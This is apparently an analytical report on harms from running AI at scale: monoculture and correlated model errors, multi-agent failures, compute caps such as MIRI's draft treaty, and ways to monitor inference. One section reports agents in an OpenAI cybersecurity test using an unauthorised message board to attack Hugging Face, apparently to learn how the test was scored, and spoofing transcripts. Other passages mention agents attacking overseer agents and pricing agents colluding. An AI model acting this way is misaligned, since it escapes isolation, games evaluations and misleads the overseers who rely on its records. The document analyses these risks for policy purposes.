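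Job seekers can overload employers with applications even if each person behaves sensibly. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and each sends 10 applications, so every employer gets 100. If AI makes writing an application almost effortless and everyone applies for every job, each employer gets 1,000. At five minutes per application, an employer would need 83 hours to read them instead of 8. There are still only 100 jobs, but an applicant who went back to sending 10 applications would fall behind the others. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that applications on the networking site LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute.

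People can flood a public consultation on proposed rules with fake comments without using AI. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to an American regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Language models weren't involved in that case, but they could make fake comments harder to detect. Officials can find copied comments by looking for repeated text, and a model can word every comment differently.

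### One model, many decisions

An employer with 1,000 applications will probably use software to sort them, and many employers may buy software built on the same model. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that when decision-makers share a scoring system, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the system is more accurate than the alternative for each of them alone.

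Independent assessors catch one another's mistakes. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all five. If all five use the same system and it gives the same answer every time, the chance is 1 in 10. Each employer's error rate is 10% either way, so checking one firm's accuracy would not reveal the difference.

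*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews later work on monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues found evidence that sharing models or training data leads different systems to fail the same people. Other researchers have shown that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. Developers could therefore provide variety without losing accuracy, although ordinary training often doesn't produce it. Peng and Garg found that monoculture also helps some job seekers, because a shared score can help them see which employers are realistic. But monoculture makes the outcome more of a gamble for applicants at high risk of rejection.

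### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand checks

An organisation can reduce errors by having many agents vote, but only if the agents don't all make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 agents decide whether an invoice is genuine, and each is wrong 5% of the time. The majority would almost never be wrong if their errors were independent, but if they all made the same errors, it would be wrong 5% of the time, like a single agent.

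Real agents fall somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two agents, then averaging *N* agents is only as good as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

independent equivalent = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ).

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.5 |

If the errors of each pair of AI agents have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent votes can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many agents vote. Adding copies of a model helps cancel out random errors, but it doesn't correct misconceptions in their shared weights.

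The last column uses a measured value. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports experiments in which ten agents built on the same model traded on the answers to 50 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama models to 0.83 for Mistral models. A market of ten honest agents got 67.6% of the answers right, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The gap is within the margin of error, but ten agents with independent judgement should have done clearly better than one.

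### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using models from several companies helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among three wrong answers would produce a match 33% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company or with similar designs, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Replacing a weak model with a better one may therefore reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones more likely to match those of other models.

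*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Taken at face value, these correlations would make the three models together worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, but they exaggerate how much the models share mistakes. Each error is the model's probability minus the outcome, 1 or 0. Two forecasters who both correctly give a 60% chance to events that happen 60% of the time would therefore have identical errors on every question, even though neither made a mistake. Some models may also have seen some of the answers during training.

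*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general objection that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence. Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions. But if each model gets 95% right on an easy half of the questions and 45% right on a hard half, they would match on about 70% overall, even with unrelated errors within each half. A researcher who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra 12 points for monoculture.

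This matters much less to a hospital or a bank that wants a second opinion than to someone trying to explain why models agree. If both models fail on hard questions, for whatever reason, the second provides little protection when it's most needed. A checker with different information, such as a clerk who phones the supplier about an invoice, would probably add more than another model reading the same document.

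The curl project may have seen AI models' shared behaviour in practice. Stenberg noticed that reporters were sending very detailed duplicates that people writing on their own would not produce. People who point the same few models at the same code seem to find the same flaws, so a hundred reports may describe far fewer than a hundred distinct flaws.

### Agents that respond to one another

Copies of an AI agent can cause problems together even if each does its own job well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

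Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. Two self-driving cars may both try to let an ambulance pass but block it because one pulls over to the left and the other to the right. One of the report's case studies covers such failures in driving, between AI systems that haven't practised together.

Agents are in conflict when they pursue different goals at one another's expense. A mild version of this may be happening in court among people who use AI. The Decoder reports that cases with lawyers now have 23% more docket entries each, which suggests that law firms are using AI too. If each side files more because the other does, both pay more and the court has more to read, but neither side gains an advantage.

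Agents that collude cooperate against someone else's interests, and they may not need to exchange messages to do it. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day if both keep prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15 on the first day, but the rival then matches its price and both earn $5 a day. Over ten days, a shop earns $100 if both keep prices high and $60 if it undercuts. A pricing agent could learn this on its own from its results. Customers would pay as if the shops had a cartel, but investigators might find no agreement to prosecute.

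Hammond and colleagues also list conditions that make these failures more likely, including agents' lack of information about one another, the structure of the networks that connect them, and competitive pressure. Two other case studies cover falsehoods that spread as one AI system passes information to the next, and agents that attacked their overseer agents without being asked to. These failures are examples of what Goemans and colleagues call "diffusion effects".

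### Trading agents

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned in April 2025 that AI-based trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also said that a trading system might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

Suppose 100 agents each hold shares and sell once the price has fallen by a set threshold, and each sale pushes the price down 0.1%. If all 100 share a model and have a threshold of 5%, a 4% shock triggers no sales, so the price falls 4%. A 5% shock triggers every agent, and the price falls 15%. If the thresholds are instead spread evenly between 0 and 20%, the same two shocks make the price fall 8% and 10%.

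The market with identical agents is therefore calmer on most days and much worse on a few, so someone who judged it by its ordinary days would think it safer. Real markets have buyers who step in when prices are low and exchanges that halt trading after large falls, so the numbers only illustrate how calm days could hide the damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest documented failure involving many agents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test on cybersecurity tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents had used a shared message board, which OpenAI had not authorised, to coordinate a hack that lasted several days. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research,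 another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the investigation.

According to the summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The summary also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Supervisors who relied on those transcripts would have been misled about what the agents were doing.

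The incident is a mixed case because it involved frontier models, and much weaker ones probably could not have broken into Hugging Face, however many were running. But the number of agents and the connection between them also mattered. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around a restriction. A single agent will almost certainly fail, but among 1,200 the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If the agents are isolated, one or two get through, but if they share a message board, all of them may learn how.

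This was a hacking test in which the agents were already looking for weaknesses, so it is weaker evidence about agents that book travel or answer customers. METR's investigation also does not establish what 1,200 older models would have done with the same message board. A controlled comparison that varied the strength of the model, the number of agents and whether they can communicate would show how much each contributed.

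## How much of this would a cap on training prevent?

A cap on training would do little about the harms people already cause with existing models, such as automated fraud and floods of machine-written complaints. It would probably prevent more of the job losses and loss of human influence that may come later, because employers and governments are unlikely to hand most of their work to agents until agents become more reliable. The effect also depends heavily on the kind of limit governments adopt. The laws now in force only use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and a draft treaty that would ban large training runs deliberately lets people keep running existing models.

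### Thresholds, caps and calls for a slower pace

Governments and researchers have attached quite different consequences to training compute.

| Limit | Training compute | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Regulators presume a systemic risk, and the developer takes on extra duties | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer reports to the government | Revoked |
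| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, combined with a revenue threshold | The developer meets transparency rules | Passed in 2025 |
| Draft treaty by researchers at MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out the training run | Proposal |

Only the last caps training. Under the other three, a developer that exceeds the threshold can keep training as long as it meets its duties.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the European and American thresholds with the United Kingdom's voluntary approach and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. The comparison's word "silent" is slightly too strong for Europe. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to account for inference compute, and an annex to the AI Act allows the European Commission to consider a model's number of users when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk. But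 wide use then leads to the same duties as high training compute, and the Act doesn't limit the number of copies.

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main rules are:

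- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no approval.
- Developers may continue training models that existed before the treaty, but with no more than 10^23 FLOP.

The ban would apply well below the 2025 frontier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times the compute of such a run, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about five times.

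To enforce the ban, governments would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an owner of a smaller cluster would struggle to break the ban in secret.

The treaty also restricts research, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical reduction of about threefold a year. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run five years from now would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, and a fixed cap would no longer limit capabilities. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) makes a similar objection to thresholds, citing an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. Part of that fall comes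 from cheaper chips, which don't reduce the compute needed.

The 2026 calls for a slower pace are less restrictive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and adds that "progress will still seem fast." According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and an attempt at global coordination. He does not want companies to stop training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes principles for legislation.

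Pacing frontier training would delay the next model without limiting how many copies of the current one companies run. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, leaving the economic and social effects. The fraud evidence suggests he overrates the safeguards, but the effects he says remain are largely driven by scale.

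### What people would still have

On the day the MIRI treaty took effect, people could keep using every model already trained, however much compute the training took. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them. The researchers accept that governments can't stop people from using those models, but think governments could prevent large modifications, since further training needs monitored chips.

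Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained for long reasoning, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1 four months later. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that R1 matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the European threshold.

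That average lag comes from benchmark scores, which may overstate the ability of models whose developers train with the tests in mind, and the gap may have changed since. Even with a lag of a year, a cap would leave the public with models about as good as last year's best. It would also make the remaining gap harder to close, because developers of open-weight models could no longer train larger ones. The owners of stronger private models could still publish their weights, or someone could steal them.

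Smaller public models are enough for many harmful uses, and they keep improving. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the research organisation RAND, analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing needed to run campaigns modelled on real cases, including a disinformation network from the Brexit referendum, a business email scam and voice-cloning fraud.

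Ten V100s, Nvidia data-centre chips from 2017, would supply more computing power than the highest estimate for any of the campaigns. Puri reports that such a system costs a few thousand dollars second-hand. The simulations measured the computing needed to produce the text, images and sound, not whether anyone would believe them. Puri also assumed the campaigns would use models with under 30 billion parameters, and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved such models are good enough. Squire's furniture test suggests that a model of that size can handle a simple scam, though the test used only simulated buyers.

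Lowering the compute limits enough to block these campaigns would do more damage elsewhere, because a rule based only on compute would block ordinary work first. Puri also measured tasks such as predicting protein structures, transcribing call-centre conversations and training recommendation systems, and each took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns.

A cap on training would not stop the cost of running existing models from falling, because engineers could still make the software more efficient. Replacing older chips with current ones would also add a lot of capacity, even if chip designs stopped improving.

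The MIRI treaty would slow the fall in costs more than a cap on training alone, because it also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips and advances in making them. Developers could still distil large models into small ones below the compute limits, though runs large enough to need approval would have to use approved methods. Costs would probably keep falling for some years as factories replaced old hardware, and then level off.

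### Would the training chips go to inference?

A cap would leave a frontier developer with many more chips than it could use for permitted training. Under the treaty's assumptions about chip speed, 200,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 84 minutes. Real training doesn't divide that efficiently across so many chips, but even a run that took a week would leave them free for most of the year. The restrictions on research would also leave fewer experiments to run.

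Under a cap on training, owners of training chips could switch them to inference without much trouble, because hardware built for training has faster connections between chips than inference needs. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of how OpenAI split its compute in autumn 2025, a complete switch would let the company run about 2.3 times as many copies of its models.

Customers would also have to want the extra output. If use were inversely proportional to price, so that halving the price doubled use, the developer would have to cut its price by about 57% to fill the chips. If demand responded less to price, some chips would sit idle, but the developer would still have a reason to sell time on them for anything above the cost of electricity.

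A cap might increase deployment for a year or two and reduce it later. Companies order chips partly because they expect to train and sell better models. If a cap ended that prospect, investors might finance fewer data centres, and the world could end up running fewer copies than it would have without a cap. I know of no study that estimates the size of either effect.

MIRI's treaty permits inference but would affect it as well as training. Inspectors could have chips switched off if they couldn't verify what the chips were doing, and could limit the speed of chips or of the connections between them. The governing council could also restrict annual production of AI chips to replacements and "modest expansion". Scher and colleagues propose this to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty to race ahead, but it would also limit deployment scale.

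A chip shortage would raise prices, but the most harmful uses would not necessarily stop first. In the earlier example of a scam call, the software cost 5 cents and the average call brought in 40 cents after the cost of moving the money. The calls would stay profitable until the software cost 40 cents, eight times as much. A charity using the same chips to translate leaflets might stop after a much smaller price increase.

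### Getting more capability from the same model

So far the comparison has held each model's ability fixed, as the test for scale-driven risk requires. In practice, using more compute to run a model, known as inference scaling, can improve its results, and a cap on training doesn't prevent this. Ord reports that using ten times the inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times the compute for pre-training would. Pre-training is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If this relationship held over several tenfold increases in inference compute, the equivalent increases in pre-training compute would multiply.

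| Inference compute per task | Equivalent increase in pre-training compute |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3 to 10 times |
| 100 times as much | 9 to 100 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 27 to 1,000 times |
| 10,000 times as much | 81 to 10,000 times |

In Ord's example, which falls within the last row, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times the inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. A model that the MIRI treaty permits would then perform like one trained with enough compute to trigger legal duties in Europe or California.

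The lower rows are much less certain than the first. Ord says that gains often stop after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research and engineering. Companies have been doing that research, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Extra inference also helps most with problems whose answers someone can check objectively, and should help less with tasks such as judging whether an employee deserves a promotion.

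DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence for this trade than it appears. Caparelli Piochi presents it as a model that was trained below the threshold and reached frontier performance through extended reasoning. But o1 also reasoned at length, so long reasoning can't by itself explain how R1 caught up. Better training methods probably explain much of it. R1 still shows that a compute threshold can miss a highly capable model.

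Inference scaling also reduces the number of tasks the same chips can handle. If each answer used 10,000 times the inference compute, the company with 200,000 chips in the earlier example could produce 3.5 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day instead of 35 billion. That is far too few for a mass scam, but more than enough for someone who needs help with one dangerous project. Inference scaling therefore weakens a cap mainly against capability-driven risks, the ones caps are meant to prevent.

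Goemans and colleagues describe other improvements that need no new base model. "Systems gain" comes from tools, elaborate instructions and teams of agents. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Building a good system takes expertise and testing, but anyone can copy the design afterwards. "Asset gain" comes from giving a model something its developer lacked, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite evidence that specialised data can improve performance as much as using a thousand times more pre-training compute would.

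Smaller models can sometimes match larger ones by using more inference. One method brought a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Such results usually concern particular tests, so they don't show that the smaller model could replace the larger one in every job.

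A better base model can also make these additions more valuable. Goemans and colleagues say that simple tools help less as models improve, but complex systems of agents can gain more from a strong model than from a weak one. A cap would then prevent both the new model and some of what people would have built around it. After a cap, capability would probably rise more slowly and unevenly for some time, with the largest gains in work that software can check.

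### Why reliability matters for jobs

The strongest argument that a cap would prevent scale-driven harm is that employers may refuse to use agents that fail too often, in which case the number of copies in use depends on how good the models are. Even an employer that can run a million agents cheaply still has to find and correct their mistakes.

METR measures a model's ability on long tasks by its time horizon. It gives the model software tasks, estimates how long skilled people need for each, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was a 50% horizon of nearly five hours but an 80% horizon of only about half an hour. Later models have done better, but the gap shows that an employer who needs dependable work could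 expect too much from a model based on its 50% horizon.

Suppose a person takes an hour over a task and costs $60. An agent's attempt costs $5, a colleague spends 40 minutes checking it for $40, and a person redoes the whole task if the agent has failed. If *p* is the chance of success, the average cost is

cost = $5 + $40 + (1 − *p*) × $60.

At a 50% success rate the agent costs $75, more than the person. At 80% it costs $57, a small saving. The employer breaks even at 75%. If inference were free, the break-even rate would fall only to 67%, because checking makes up most of the cost. Cheaper inference therefore does little to make up for an unreliable model when the work is slow to check.

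When checking is easy, even an unreliable agent can be worth using. If checking took five minutes, the agent would be worth using at any success rate above 17%. Programmers can often test code automatically, which may help explain why agents have spread quickly in software. Scammers don't have to check at all, which is why current models are good enough for many frauds but not for most jobs.

Employers could still get somewhat better results from agents under a cap by giving them narrower tasks, writing better tests or having them try again when a test fails. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 87.5%. But copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Retrying also helps only if the employer has an easy way to recognise the successful attempt.

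A cap would probably not reverse the shortfall in junior hiring that AI may already have caused, because the existing models would remain. It could prevent much of what might follow if agents became reliable enough to do whole jobs with little checking. It would not prevent the gradual automation that more chips alone would bring in Restrepo's model.

### How fast would adoption be anyway?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that frontier advances determine how quickly AI has effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, and argue that adoption is limited by how quickly people, organisations and institutions can change. They compare AI with electricity, among other technologies. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with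 an electric motor until they rearranged their buildings and working practices around many small motors, which took decades. Hospitals, courts and banks may have to change as much before they can rely on AI, and safety rules will slow adoption further.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a cap would make less difference to employment over the next few years than the time-horizon argument suggests. Without a cap, newer models would go partly unused because organisations would still be learning to use existing ones. The same reasoning supports the claim that a cap would leave much of the harm in place, because existing models would not yet have had most of their effect. A cap might even speed up some adoption, because firms that have put off redesigning their work in case next year's model does it differently would have less reason to wait.

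The argument fits organisations much better than it fits individuals who want to send something. Plaintiffs who draft their own lawsuits with a chatbot don't have to reorganise a workplace first, and neither did the people who sent junk reports to the curl project. The institutions that receive these lawsuits and reports do have to reorganise, so slow adaptation can make the harms worse.

### Harm by harm

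A cap's effect thus depends on whether existing models can do the damage. The last column of the table gives rough judgements of how much harm a cap would prevent, compared with continued training, if it began now and held.

| Harm | What existing models already allow | What better models would add | What a cap would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Less need for juniors in some exposed occupations, by a disputed amount | Agents that do whole jobs with little checking | Little of the present shortfall, but perhaps most of the severe later losses |
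| Lost human influence over institutions | Officials and managers who approve AI drafts without reading them closely | Agents that could run offices, firms or security forces almost without staff | Most of the extreme outcomes, but not growing dependence on current tools |
| Fraud | Automated phishing, fake sales and days of friendly conversation | Convincing live video and the final stage of large scams | Little |
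| Influence campaigns | Almost free posts and persuasive conversations | Somewhat more persuasive conversations and personas that are harder to detect | Little, since attention is the main limit |
| Overloaded institutions | Large numbers of plausible complaints, lawsuits, papers and applications | More expert submissions, both useful and deceptive | Little of the volume, but some of the most demanding material |
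| Shared errors and interacting agents | Many organisations that depend on a few models | Delegation of more important decisions and agents better able to evade restrictions | Some of the severe failures, but not the dependence on a few models |

The first two rows are the least certain, because they depend on how much employers can do with existing models. If better tools and checks were enough to automate most office work, a cap would prevent much less than the table suggests. A cap could also worsen the risk in the last row. With fewer new models to choose from, more organisations might settle on the same old ones, and a flaw in one model would affect every organisation using it.

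### The defenders' reply

Supporters of caps can accept most of this. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a superintelligence that could destroy humanity, and they wrote the treaty so that people could go on using current AI. They never claimed it would solve every problem, so continued fraud under it would not show that it fails against the danger they had in mind. To refute them, a critic would have to argue that the danger is remote, that a cap wouldn't hold, or that its drawbacks would be too great.

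They also make the broader claim that a halt would be effective against mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, so people who don't worry about superintelligence might support it too. The evidence partly contradicts this. The claim is plausible for systems that nobody has trained yet, but doubtful for job losses that existing agents could cause as they become cheaper, and mostly wrong for misuse that existing models already make easy.

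How much a cap would prevent also depends on its level. MIRI acknowledges that someone mainly concerned about jobs might set it so low that nobody could train a model better than those that existed before the treaty, since even small improvements could have large effects on employment. MIRI itself aims to stop dangerous systems, and it chose a limit below the frontier as a precaution. That cap would probably still hold back most general improvements at first, but it is not guaranteed to keep every new model below the best old one.

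A better argument for a cap is that it works best before dangerous models exist. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which takes "more invasive measures". Timing also matters for lesser harms, because nobody can recall published weights, and each stronger model released this way permanently adds to what scammers and careless employers can use. A cap of 10^24 FLOP in 2022 would probably have ruled out GPT-4 and the models that researchers later used in the phishing experiments. A cap adopted now would leave those models in use, but it could keep more capable ones from becoming just as cheap and widespread.

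## Can the running of models be limited or monitored?

A cap on training leaves people free to run the models they already have, so a government that wants to reduce harm from those models has to regulate inference or intervene where the harm occurs. Companies that sell access to models already identify their customers, count their tokens and suspend some accounts. These controls work fairly well against ordinary misuse of commercial services, but they do little about people who run open-weight models on their own computers and rarely affect harms from lawful use, such as an employer replacing staff.

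### Why inference is harder to see than training

The chips in a frontier training run constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them close together, where they are hard to hide. Inference is much easier to spread out. A company that runs 8 million agents on 200,000 chips could put ten chips at each of 20,000 sites, and agents with separate tasks would work much as before.

Ansari describes networks that split a single request among computers in different places. A request can also cross several borders when a user in one country sends it to a company based in a second, which answers it in a data centre in a third, on chips from a manufacturer in a fourth. Each government then controls only part of the transaction.

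The purpose of a request is even harder to observe than its location, because writing a fraudulent letter from a landlord takes the same compute as writing an honest one. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 serves a fraud, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it flags 95 fraudulent ones and 9,999 honest ones. Only about 1 flag in 106 is correct, so reviewers have to read many innocent people's messages to find each fraudulent request.

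### A speed limit

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limits on both training and inference in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. No more than 10^27 FLOP could go into any output of a model, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Operators would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. About 1,000 H100s can reach 10^18 FLOP per second.

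The limit of 10^27 FLOP covers every computation that could have affected the output, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the model's work on the answer. If another model wrote some of the training data, its computation counts too, back to the point where a person made a significant change. A developer who used 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model could use at most 10^26 more on one answer. The limit restricts some of the inference scaling that a cap on training alone would allow.

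Neither limit would restrict deployment scale much. The example agent that writes 50 tokens a second uses 4.9 trillion FLOP per second, and the speed limit is about 20 million times higher. All 8 million of the company's agents would use only 40% of the permitted speed, even if regulators counted them as a single system. Aguirre chose these limits to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and relies mainly on liability and licensing for less extreme systems.

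A much lower limit could reduce the number of agents, but regulators would have to decide what counts as one system. If the limit applied to each system, a company could split its agents into 100 nominally independent systems and run 100 times as many. A limit on each company's total inference compute would be harder to avoid by relabelling, though the company's customers could still buy from several providers.

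Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips. A chip would run for a licensed amount of computation and then need new permission, so a regulator could stop it by withholding permission. He compares this to the security features in phones, which he considers well proven, and believes the relevant chips already have what a first version needs. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that attackers could hack current versions of these features on AI chips, and think governments may have to replace insecure chips. The phone comparison is probably too optimistic, because a government trying to unlock its own data centre has far more money and time than a phone thief.

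### Identity checks on cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out computing power have duties similar to those of banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious ones. The American government would set a compute threshold and update it as technology changes. Providers would keep records on customers above it and report high-risk ones. The government would also need staff able to run the scheme, and would seek similar rules abroad so that customers could not avoid it by switching to foreign providers.

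Egan and Heim want their scheme to cover only developers of frontier models, so it would miss most scale-driven harm. Ten rented H100s could run about 400 copies of the example model, and Puri estimated that even ten much older chips could supply the computing for a disinformation or fraud campaign. A threshold low enough to cover customers this small would also cover many university departments and small firms.

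Companies that sell access to finished models could also check their customers' identities. Ansari thinks the idea applies to them, but they would have to handle huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few large customers. Banking gives some reason to think this is feasible. Governments have developed international rules against money laundering over thirty years, and those rules now apply in more than 200 jurisdictions. Officials adjust the reporting thresholds as they learn. The system depends on cooperation because criminals move money to wherever checks are weakest.

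Identity checks help most by making bans last. People whom the curl project banned for junk reports could open new accounts. Suppose a scammer earns 35 cents a call, as in the earlier example, but has to buy a false identity for $50 to open an account. The scammer loses money if the provider closes the account within about 140 calls. If the provider takes 1,000 calls to notice, the identity costs only 5 cents a call and the scam is still profitable.

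Criminals can also get around identity checks by using a front company, paying someone to open an account, or finding a reseller that asks few questions. The checks therefore raise criminals' costs but may not stop them. They also do nothing about lawful uses, since a company that replaces its clerks with agents has no reason to hide its name.

### What providers can monitor

Providers see more of what happens during inference than anyone except the user. They know which account sent a request and how many tokens it used, and they can often read the text unless the customer has a special arrangement. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps them for 90. Anthropic's policy allows its safety staff to slow down, suspend or end a customer's access.

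How long a provider keeps these logs matters most for romance scams, which can take weeks to recognise. OpenAI lets approved customers opt out of having their content retained. This protects hospitals and law firms, but it removes the record an investigator would need if an approved customer misused the service.

Providers also limit how much each customer can use. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests a minute, or 72,000 a day. If a scam conversation takes 20 short requests, one account could hold 3,600 conversations a day, and if 1 in 1,000 succeeded, it would find three or four victims. OpenAI's highest standard tier allows $200,000 of use a month, enough for 4 million political conversations at the 5 cents that Chen and colleagues paid. Providers could set lower limits for new customers, but a determined user could open several accounts or divide the work among companies, none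 of which would see the whole campaign.

A law that required "output filtering" would also be vague unless it specified the kind of filter, because the four companies Ansari studied do it differently. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure. Anthropic enforces its own policy on its servers, while Google lets customers adjust thresholds for several categories of harm. OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers have to call themselves, so a customer who intends harm can skip it. OpenAI also monitors its service for abuse, so skipping the check doesn't remove all supervision.

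Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum, a commercial contract in force in 2026, directly sets rules for running models. It requires 60 days of logging of prompts and responses for certain powerful models that Google hosts, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. This applies regardless of the developer's usual retention policy, and Google can withdraw access. The addendum shows that a cloud company can impose conditions on models it didn't make. But it covers very capable models, while cheap ones are good enough for most simple scams.

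### Identifiers for agents

When an agent files a complaint or places an order, the recipient often can't tell whose agent it is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "identity binding", which is checking a person's or organisation's legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity doesn't have to be public, since a website might receive only a code that investigators could trace to the owner. Certification would add assurance about how the agent behaves, and an agent ID would combine this information.

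Agents are hard to identify by their behaviour, because the same prompt can lead to different actions each time. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that standards bodies therefore mostly treat agents as running programs and give them digital certificates. Some designs also name the owner in the certificate, so that an investigator can trace an action through the chain of delegation to a person or company.

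The wrong person may still hold a certificate or digital key. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a key proves neither who is operating an agent nor which code it is running. It proposes combining a biometric check on the operator with a cryptographic proof of which program ran. The researchers built a working prototype, but this does not show that millions of businesses would accept the cost and inconvenience.

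Identifiers would be most useful to institutions that receive too much machine output. If an agency got 10,000 comments on a proposed rule, it could see that 9,000 came from agents with three owners, and weigh them accordingly. A court or journal could limit submissions per owner instead of per account. After a failure involving many agents, investigators could find out which ones took part and ask their owners to shut them down.

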